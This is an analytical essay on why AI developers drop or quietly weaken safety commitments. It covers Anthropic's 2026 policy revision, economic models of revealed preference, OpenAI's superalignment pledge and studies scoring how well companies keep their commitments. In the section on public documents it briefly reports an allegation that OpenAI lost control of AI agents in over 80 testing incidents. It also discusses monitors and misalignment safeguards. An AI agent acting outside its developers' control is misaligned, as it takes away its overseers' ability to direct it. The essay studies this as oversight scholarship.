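That commitment always had exceptions. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Until February, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if rivals lacked them. It now starts from weaker protections, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

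Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME the explanation that most news reports repeated. Futurism quotes him as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its own, longer announcement, Anthropic said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that the strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone. It illustrated the last point with RAND's judgment on the highest level of security.

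Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, described it mainly as a correction of design flaws. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, and he felt enormous pressure to declare that models had not crossed them. He also thought the policy might require the business to make great sacrifices for modest gains in safety.

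| Reason given | Cause | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitors are racing ahead, so stopping alone helps nobody | Rivalry | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its competitors adopt strong protections, and it still won't wait |
| The highest security level is out of reach | Incapacity | Another developer reaches it, or Anthropic declines outside help in getting there |
| Tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold | Doubt | Better tests give clear results, and Anthropic still won't tie a pause to them |
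| The threat of a pause distorted risk assessments | Doubt | With the threat gone, the assessments are no franker than before |
| The protections cost too much for the risk they remove | Cost | A protection becomes cheap, and Anthropic still leaves it out |

Incapacity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic may well be unable to reach the highest level of security, but any company is able to pause, so there must also have been a reason for not wanting to stop. Karnofsky's account supports this, since he saw no way to reach such security within about two years except by pausing development or slowing it about as much as a pause would. Being unable to reach the highest level also doesn't explain why Anthropic moved the next level down, RAND's Security Level 4, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry, a change GovAI points out.

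Karnofsky's remark about pressure is in one respect the most credible of the five reasons, because it gives readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier risk assessments, although he added that he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. But the admission also supports the change he wanted, so it is only partly against his interest. The pressure came from the downsides of a pause, so this reason also depends on those downsides being too great.

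The main question is then whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if every competitor had been bound to pause too. The answer would help show whether rivalry or cost was the reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, though it adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky said that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, which is what a developer held back by rivalry would say. He also wrote of seeking the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", which sounds more like a concern about cost.

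Karnofsky, however, does not think the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, as it is usually described. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back, so a binding agreement would suit them both. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. That would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, so he presumably means that these companies wouldn't want a joint pause either. In that case, voluntary agreements have little chance and only a law could bind them.

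Karnofsky also denies that a recent loss of hope for regulation prompted the change. He already knew the prospects for regulation were poor and had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025. But Anthropic lists the political climate among its reasons. Both can be right, because he is describing what triggered the revision and the company is describing the conditions that made it necessary. Anthropic might have kept the promise if strong regulation had been on the way, so the lack of it could be a cause even if managers had known about it for a long time. Investigators who look only for what changed just before a withdrawal would miss this kind of cause.

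Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides a test of the rivalry explanation. In an appendix, Anthropic says that it will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that can greatly speed up research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. If either situation arose and the company carried on regardless, the rivalry explanation would be in doubt. However, Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is clear, and if it is cautious it might never decide that it is. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, so anyone applying the test also has to check the wording in force at the time.

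Events since February offer some evidence. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that the company warned again in June that slowing down alone could backfire. But in November it slowed down alone for six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, the six weeks Anthropic gave up are nearly half of such a gap.

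A strict reading of Kaplan's explanation, that stopping alone helps nobody, doesn't fit this well. A milder reading, that competition limits how long Anthropic will wait but doesn't rule out waiting, does fit. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but in the same essay he proposes a law to control the pace of the whole industry. A company held back by rivalry should want such a law more than one held back by cost, though asking for it commits a company to little while Congress has passed nothing. On balance, rivalry is the most likely main cause of the February change, with cost close behind, and the evidence so far doesn't clearly separate the two.

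### The quarrel over broken promises

Much of the criticism concerned what people at Anthropic had said before. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects such statements in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In one exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it.

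Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were and never claimed they couldn't move. Habryka replies that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely concedes the point. He says that he and many colleagues presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgment.

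These critics mostly accept Anthropic's stated reasons for the change. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people who break promises should answer for doing so. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing in advance that it would not keep its word, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking it later. He objects that people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic had benefited from their reliance.

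Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause demanded almost nothing of the company at the time, because no model was near the higher thresholds, and it helped the company answer its critics. The promise could harm Anthropic only later, through the anger of people who had believed it. Mowshowitz argues that such anger was the only thing enforcing the commitment. If so, Anthropic's managers suffered a penalty in February, and they have less credibility left to lose. Listeners should give less weight to the company's new intentions than they gave to the old ones, at least until it has kept a few to its own disadvantage.

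Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise to pause and follow through, which by its own account would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals instead. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

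They acknowledge limits to their defence. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that the new reports leave the company assessing its own work. They also say that a company which blames a collective action problem should be pressing harder for regulation than Anthropic was at the time. Their main argument concerns whether the decision was defensible, and doesn't settle why Anthropic's managers made it. They could have chosen the best of three options because it was also the most profitable.

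### Why a convenient reason can still be true

If a developer would give a reason whether or not it was true, hearing it shouldn't change how likely an observer thinks it is. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that incapacity kept a developer from using a measure. The developer then says that the measure can't be built in time. It would have said so in either case, so the probability stays at 40%. Readers who distrust companies can easily treat such a reason as false because it is self-serving, but lowering the probability to 10% is as unjustified as raising it to 90%.

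A developer that really can't build something has to give the same convenient explanation as one that is making an excuse. RAND's judgment about the highest level of security suits Anthropic very well, but that has no bearing on whether it is correct. Investigators can usually look for evidence that doesn't come from the developer, such as an outside assessment or a competitor that has done what the developer says it can't.

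Mills noticed that accusers have a vocabulary of motives too. In his example, a labour leader says that he acts to raise the workers' standard of living, and a businessman replies that the leader really wants the workers' money for himself. Each explanation satisfies the speaker's own side. Critics of AI companies likewise accept "they did it for the money" without asking for evidence, although it is often right.

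Some cynicism about developers' stated reasons is based on their past conduct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, says that as far as he can recall, every AI company that promised to do something safe and expensive went back on it when it had to pay. He allows one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. A list of kept and broken promises could refute this claim. Yudkowsky also asks people to judge only by final outcomes and ignore earlier hopeful signs. That protects them from being fooled by announcements, but it also delays any correction, because a supporter of his view can always say that the outcome isn't final yet.

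A cynical explanation of a developer's behaviour is uninformative if it fits every outcome. Someone who attributes the November delay to concern for the share price, but would have attributed a refusal to delay to greed, has an explanation that makes both equally likely and so learns nothing from either. Mowshowitz did better in April. He predicted that Anthropic would go ahead almost regardless of risk whenever holding back was expensive, and promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Whether the November delay, at six weeks, counts as extended is debatable. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

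## What choices reveal and what they leave open

Critics often judge AI companies by their conduct because they don't trust the companies' statements. If a company says it cares about safety but leaves a cheap monitor switched off, they say the choice shows its "revealed preference". The phrase comes from economics, where people have argued for decades about how much anyone can learn from a choice alone.

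### From choices to wants

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to explain what people buy without referring to anything in their minds. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) explains that economists widely thought "utility" impossible to measure, so Samuelson wanted to rely on observable choices. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she has, in Samuelson's terms, revealed a preference for tea. If prices change and she buys the coffee although she can still afford the tea, her choices are inconsistent. If she stays consistent across many prices and incomes, an economist can use her past purchases to narrow down what she would buy at prices she has never faced.

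In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) calls this more a thought experiment than a practical proposal, because researchers rarely see one person choose at many different prices. People who study AI developers see even fewer choices. A developer usually decides once whether to run a test on a particular model, at one cost and with one set of competitors.

The main objection is that choices depend on beliefs and constraints as well as wants. Beck repeats the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will wrongly expect her to choose it again. Hausman rejects the theory on these grounds in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, a chapter of his 2012 book. A manager who wants a monitor but wrongly thinks it isn't ready makes the same choice as one who doesn't want it. Sen had already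 argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people may act on a moral code. Two prisoners who both refuse to confess seem to care about each other's sentences, but they may only be following a rule.

Some economists and philosophers avoid the objection by defining a preference as a pattern of choices and nothing more. This lets their theory apply however people make up their minds. But Beck points out that a preference in this sense can't explain a choice, since "she chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" would only mean that she chose it because she chose it. The same is true of "the developer skipped the test because it prefers speed". That statement may help a regulator predict what the developer will do next, but the regulator can't learn from it what would change the developer's mind.

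### Why different causes look the same

Doubt, cost, rivalry and incapacity can each lead a developer not to adopt a safety measure, so an outsider cannot identify the reason from that choice alone.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a Newsweek report on why professional ice hockey players didn't wear helmets, published after a stick injured one player's brain. The star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players believed that a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared that opponents would laugh at them. One said he knew it was foolish, but he didn't wear a helmet "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Spectators could see that the players were bareheaded, but not why. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet, but Schelling remarks that television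 viewers knew he hadn't. Awrey's conduct shows that his announcement was a poor prediction of what he would do, but it doesn't show which of these reasons stopped him.

Manski shows the same problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum such as $100 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing. Many proposers offer half, which experimental economists took as evidence that people value fairness. But a selfish proposer would also offer half if they believed that the other player would certainly accept $50 and would accept $40 two times in three. Offering $40 would then earn the proposer $60 two-thirds of the time, or $40 on average, while offering $50 would earn a certain $50.

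Manski considers six types of proposer in an ultimatum game, combining two aims (selfish and fair-minded) with three beliefs about what the other player will accept. Four types offer $50, one offers $25 and one offers about $67, so only the two unusual offers identify the proposer's type. Leaving a safety measure unused is often the usual choice among AI developers, so it is also weak evidence of a developer's reasons.

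Manski's work on education shows that a researcher who misjudges how young people estimate the returns to schooling may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about those returns. Critics of a developer that leaves a monitor unused can make the same mistake. If they are sure the monitor works and assume the managers are too, indifference to safety will seem the obvious reason for not using it, even if the managers simply doubt that it works.

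### A simple model of adoption

A small model makes the problem easier to see. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers that one can read as millions of dollars. A developer that is able to adopt a measure does so if:

*qV* > *C* + (1 − *s*)*D*

- *q* is the chance, in the developer's opinion, that the measure works.
- *V* is the value the developer puts on the reduction in risk.
- *C* is the measure's own cost to the developer.
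- *D* is what the developer would lose to its rivals if none of them adopted the measure.
- *s* is the share of rivals that adopt it, from 0 to 1.

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the total cost. If half the rivals adopt the measure, for example, the developer loses only half of *D*. The comparison applies only to developers that can build the measure.

The table compares the measure's benefit with its cost for three hypothetical developers whose rivals have not adopted it, first as things stand and then after a single change.

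| Developer | As things stand | Proof that it works (*q* = 1) | All rivals adopt (*s* = 1) | Cheaper version (*C* = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt (*q* = 0.1, *V* = 20, *C* = 3, *D* = 2) | 2 < 5, declines | 20 > 5, adopts | 2 < 3, declines | 2 < 3, declines |
| Rivalry (*q* = 0.8, *V* = 10, *C* = 3, *D* = 10) | 8 < 13, declines | 10 < 13, declines | 8 > 3, adopts | 8 < 11, declines |
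| Cost (*q* = 0.8, *V* = 2, *C* = 3, *D* = 0.5) | 1.6 < 3.5, declines | 2 < 3.5, declines | 1.6 < 3, declines | 1.6 > 1.5, adopts |

All three developers decline at first, and each change affects only one developer's decision. Someone who could make these changes one at a time could tell the developers apart.

A law usually makes several changes at once. Suppose a binding rule makes every rival adopt the measure and fines a developer 4 for not using it. Adopting the measure then no longer means losing ground to rivals, and it avoids the fine, so the developer adopts if *qV* + 4 > *C*. The value of *qV* + 4 is 6 for the doubter, 12 for the developer held back by rivalry and 5.6 for the one held back by cost. *C* is 3 for all of them, so all three comply. Their compliance shows that the law works, but it doesn't show why each of them left the measure unused before.

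A smaller fine would be more informative. With a fine of 0.5, only the developer held back by rivalry complies. With a fine of 1.2, the developer held back by doubt also complies, while the one held back by cost still pays the fine. A developer that can't build the measure will break the rule however large the fine is, so breaking a strict rule is better evidence of why a developer left the measure unused than obeying one is.

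Exemptions can also help. According to The Hockey News' *Helmet Holdouts*, the National Hockey League required helmets for players who entered the league after 1 June 1979, but players who had signed their first professional contract before then could opt out by signing a waiver. These veterans were soon surrounded by players in helmets and still had a free choice, as in the *s* = 1 column of the table. A veteran who still played without a helmet could no longer explain his choice by saying that other players didn't wear one. About 30% of players went without a helmet in the 1978–79 season, and only a handful did ten years later. But many veterans had retired by then, so the fall doesn't show how many changed their minds.

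### What the table makes too easy

The numbers in the table were chosen to separate the causes cleanly. A developer with *q* = 0.5, *V* = 8, *C* = 3 and *D* = 2 also declines, because *qV* is 4 and *C* + *D* is 5, but any one of the three changes would lead it to adopt. Doubt, rivalry and cost all contribute to its decision, and none dominates.

A developer's response to a lower price can also mislead. The doubter in the table rejects the cheaper version only because using it would still mean losing 2 to rivals. If that loss were 0.5, the doubter would adopt the cheaper version, since the expected benefit of 2 would exceed the total cost of 1.5. An observer might then conclude that cost had been the problem, even though the developer still gives the measure only a one in ten chance of working.

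The choice depends on *q* and *V* only through their product. A developer that gives a measure a 10% chance of working and values the risk reduction at 20 has an expected benefit of 2. So does a developer that is certain the measure works and values the risk reduction at 2. If their other numbers are equal, the two make the same choice at every price and whatever their rivals do, so no record of such choices, however long, can distinguish them. New evidence about whether the measure works can, because it changes the first developer's estimate but not the second's.

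Manski's remedy is to ask people directly for their beliefs, stated as probabilities. An investigator would ask a developer for its *q*. The developer can still give a false figure, so a forecast its engineers wrote down before the decision would be better evidence than one a spokesman gives afterwards.

Outsiders can also read too much into differences between companies or periods. In the table, the developer held back by rivalry adopts the measure once more than half of its rivals have it. An industry of such developers can be stable with everyone using the measure or with nobody using it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar in a more detailed model of two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end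 their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by choosing a different speed. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so firms with the same aims, beliefs and costs may do either.

A firm that cares only about its own profits may still slow down, because a disaster would end those profits. Whether a company slows down or races is therefore only weak evidence of whether its leaders care about the public.

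### Tests that count against a cause

Outsiders can't use the model to identify a cause from one choice, but they can use it to decide which cases to examine. They can look for cases in which one of a safety measure's drawbacks is nearly absent and see whether the developer still declines to use the measure.

If a developer leaves a nearly free measure unused, cost is probably not the reason. When *C* and *D* are both tiny, a developer able to adopt the measure declines only if *qV* is tiny too. It may think the measure is useless, or care so little about the risk that even a small effort is too much. When this inference fails, it is usually because outsiders have overlooked a consequence of adopting the measure. A test for dangerous abilities may take an afternoon to run, but a bad result could delay a launch for months or put on record that the company knew of a danger. Karnofsky's account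 of the pressure at Anthropic to find that models had not crossed a threshold is an example. Investigators should therefore ask what the developer would have had to do if the test had gone badly.

Incapacity is a less likely explanation if the developer already uses the measure elsewhere at a similar cost. Suppose a company monitors how customers use its model but not how its own staff use it. The company evidently knows how to build a monitor. It probably doesn't regard monitors in general as useless or wrong, so the comparison also counts against doubt and ideology. The company can reply that the two cases are less alike than they look, for example because staff give the model far longer tasks, or that the same few engineers would have to work on both monitors. The point about engineers becomes weaker with time, since the company can hire or train more of them if it wants the second monitor.

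Rivalry is a poor explanation when a developer far ahead of its competitors still declines a safety measure, because *D* should be small for a company that can lose some time without losing its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this a little experimental support. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development and moved one step, or unsafe development and moved one and a half. Unsafe development also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players tended to choose it less often when they were ahead and more often when they were behind.

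Fernández Domingos and Han designed the experiment to test whether players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and whether people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. They had predicted both, but the data supported neither. The effect of being ahead comes from a later, exploratory analysis, and it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor, which fits the idea that rivals' conduct matters. The experiment doesn't show that companies behave as the players did.

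A leading developer can dispute the test by saying that it doesn't know how far ahead it is, because competitors may have stronger models that they haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The test is also unconvincing unless the lead is clearly longer than the delay a measure would cause. A developer two months ahead would fall behind if a measure took three months.

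Developers can also learn what outsiders are looking for. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) considers a person, Alice, who knows that somebody is inferring her preferences from her choices and chooses with this in mind. Its main result is that nobody can then infer what Alice wants, even under some fairly strong assumptions about her preferences. Inference becomes possible again with a further assumption, for example that her concern for privacy is simply added to her other preferences. A developer that knows the tests above could adopt every cheap and visible measure to look conscientious, and still leave out the expensive ones. Its behaviour where it expects nobody to look is better evidence, but outsiders seldom see it.

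### Where the model fails

A developer would often gain something by being the only one without the measure, but the model assumes it wouldn't. A hockey player without a helmet may see better than opponents who all wear one, so he may stay bareheaded even when *s* is 1. He could still want a rule for everyone. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players who went without helmets when left to themselves almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots. According to the table, cost would seem to hold such a player back, since he doesn't change when the others do, but his actual reason is the advantage over rivals. His vote separates the two explanations, and because the ballot is secret, he has no audience to please. AI developers give their views on regulation in public, so their support for a rule may be insincere.

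Ideology can make *V* negative. A developer that rejects a remote shutdown switch on principle sees the switch as harmful, and more harmful the better it works. Suppose *V* is −5, *C* is 3 and the developer has no rivals to worry about. At *q* = 0.8 the expected benefit is −4, and proof that the switch works lowers it to −5, so evidence that would persuade a doubter makes this developer more opposed. The fine of 4 that changed the other three developers' decisions wouldn't change this one's, which would take a fine of more than 7, or more than 8 after the proof.

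In a case of organisational failure, nobody compared the benefit with the cost. Suppose a company's managers would give a monitor an 80% chance of working (*q* = 0.8) and value the risk reduction at 10 (*V* = 10), and the monitor costs 1 and doesn't put the company at a disadvantage to its rivals. The benefit is 8, but nobody has the job of deciding, so the monitor stays off. An observer who treats this as a choice, and who estimates *q* correctly, will calculate that *V* is at most 1.25, an eighth of its true value, and will probably report that the company doesn't care about safety.

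## Comparing safety commitments with conduct

An outsider who knows only that a developer left a safety measure unused can seldom tell why. A promise helps, because it shows what the developer said it would do before knowing what it would have to give up to keep it.

To use a dated public commitment as evidence, an investigator finds the moment when keeping it conflicted with the developer's other interests, then records what the developer did and how it explained itself. That moment matters most because sincere and insincere companies will probably both keep a promise to test their models when they have nothing ready to launch. They are much more likely to act differently if a finished model fails the test in the week of its planned release.

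The investigator also needs the wording that was in force at the time of the conduct, because developers sometimes change a document without changing its label. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Meta replaced version 1.1 of its safety framework in early 2025 with a different text under the same version number. One deletion narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most capable ones to only those that exceed them. Two people who had each saved "version 1.1" could therefore give different but accurate accounts of what Meta had promised.

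In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", research on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. Keeping the promise soon meant giving up scarce chips that OpenAI also needed to train and run its products. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying that it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving the promised 20%.

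Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on how one reads it. It could mean a fifth of the company's July 2023 computing power in each of four years, or a fifth spread over the four years, which is 5% a year. OpenAI's computing power was growing, so either amount would have been a shrinking share of what the company had. The four years run until 2027, but OpenAI no longer has the team that was supposed to use the chips.

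Incapacity is unlikely, since OpenAI had the chips. Doubt is possible but not very likely, because the company had put its chief scientist in charge of the research less than a year before. Cost and rivalry both fit, and no public evidence shows whether OpenAI would have handed over the chips if its competitors had made the same pledge. Organisational failure fits too, because if nobody had settled how much 20% came to or when the team would get it, the team had to compete with other urgent work each time it asked for chips.

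### Scoring the White House commitments

People remember broken promises better than kept ones, so a collection of famous cases will make developers look worse than they are. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this selection effect by scoring every promise in one set. The White House obtained these eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple made the same commitments in July 2024.

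Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team didn't count leaks or press reports, and gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described.

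The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments differ even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 35% |
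| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The paper also gives 23% for the last commitment. The figures differ because the paper's table of scores gives Palantir full marks, but its text lists Palantir among the 11 companies with zero.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or suited their business. They averaged 92% for marking the images and audio their models generate, but that figure is partly an artefact of the scoring, which gave full marks to the eight companies that generate neither. The other eight still averaged 84%. All 16 companies report what their models can do, which also serves as advertising.

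The low score for weight security may mean that few companies protect their weights well, or that they protect them but keep quiet about it because details could help an attacker. Their promise to secure the weights didn't require them to publish how. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the missing rewards, however, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it. The eight companies that published no scheme covering their AI systems probably had none. The scores can't show why, but some of these companies build few models of their own, so the commitment may have meant little to them.

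Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps towards a commitment even if the company was doing the opposite elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Public documents may also be incomplete. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, OpenAI, the company with the highest score, left about two thirds of the incidents out of its public documents.

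The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anyone's conduct. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They also scored the companies only once, at the end of 2024, and didn't look for times when keeping a promise would have hurt a company.

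### How developers rewrite their promises

A developer that no longer wants to keep a commitment can break it or rewrite it. To study the rewriting, Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared successive versions. Five developers had published only one version, so the comparison covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions, counting a commitment again each time the developer revised the document.

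Each commitment was kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what has to happen in response to a result. Changing "we will" to "we may" was material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength was not.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, but excluding those cases lowers the share only to 70%. The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's 2026 revision. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower the share to about 48% of all material changes. The study therefore shows that developers usually loosened the existing commitments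 they changed, but not that their frameworks became weaker overall.

Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post. xAI published no such account for its four revisions, so the check covers the remaining eight pairs of versions, which contain 392 material changes. The strict measure counts a change as silent unless a reader could learn from the account that the specific commitment changed and in which direction. The lenient measure counts a change as silent only if the account mentions neither the commitment nor the group it belongs to.

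| Type of change | Number | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

One of Google DeepMind's changes falls between the two measures. Its threshold for dangerous AI research used to apply once a model made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, with "2x" as the example. The new version replaces the dates and the example with "from historical rates", while DeepMind said in the announcement that it had sharpened its definitions. Another change, by OpenAI, is missing from the company's twelve-item change log on both measures. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, but the 2025 version leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion.

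Some developers openly say when they have loosened a safety commitment. Meta states in its change log that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

Anthropic began loosening its promise to pause sixteen months before the February 2026 change that critics objected to. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy said the company would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024, the second version replaced this, for models that needed the next level of safeguards, with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. A separate promise to pause training over missing security remained until February 2026, when Anthropic openly dropped it.

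Zhu uses the gap between 70% and 52% to choose between two explanations for the silence, structural secrecy and decoupling. Under structural secrecy, the people who write the change log don't know about much of what changed. He argues that they would then miss changes unevenly, but would have no reason to miss weakenings more often than strengthenings. Decoupling does predict the gap, because an organisation that displays its rules to outsiders has a reason to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu still doesn't infer intent, because the people who write change logs may simply be the ones who championed the new measures.

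That concession weakens his argument against structural secrecy. If the people who write a change log mainly describe the improvements they worked on and don't know much about the rest, the log will be lopsided even if they are honest. New commitments don't fit either explanation very well, since developers left 62% of them unannounced on the strict measure, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings nearly disappears. Developers mention the area of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but for weakenings they more often leave out which way the commitment moved.

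The coding also has limits. Zhu wrote the rules and was the only human coder, while Claude models helped with the first coding and did all the repeat codings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study, though the share of weakenings is still 67% without its revisions. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement with him on whether the developer had announced a change was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient one, because a review of disputed cases moved it only from 67% to 64% but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%.

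The gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on only 54 strengthenings. It is in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, but four of those seven each contain four strengthenings or fewer. Weaker wording also doesn't prove that a company's safety practice has weakened, because the company may still do what it no longer promises.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. Outsiders could only guess at the time whether the company had those safeguards ready, but OpenAI's documents indicate that it did not.

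OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table with separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. For models with "High" cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. Only the risk column includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI says it intended to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy.

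Several critics found the text clear. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, which made the accusation.

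*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in April 2025, is better evidence for OpenAI's side. It lists safeguards against misalignment as "probably" a consequence of High cyber capability. A note adds that they might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, but that "it's not clear". The post is hostile to OpenAI and was published ten months before the dispute, so its doubt about the wording is unlikely to be an excuse for OpenAI.

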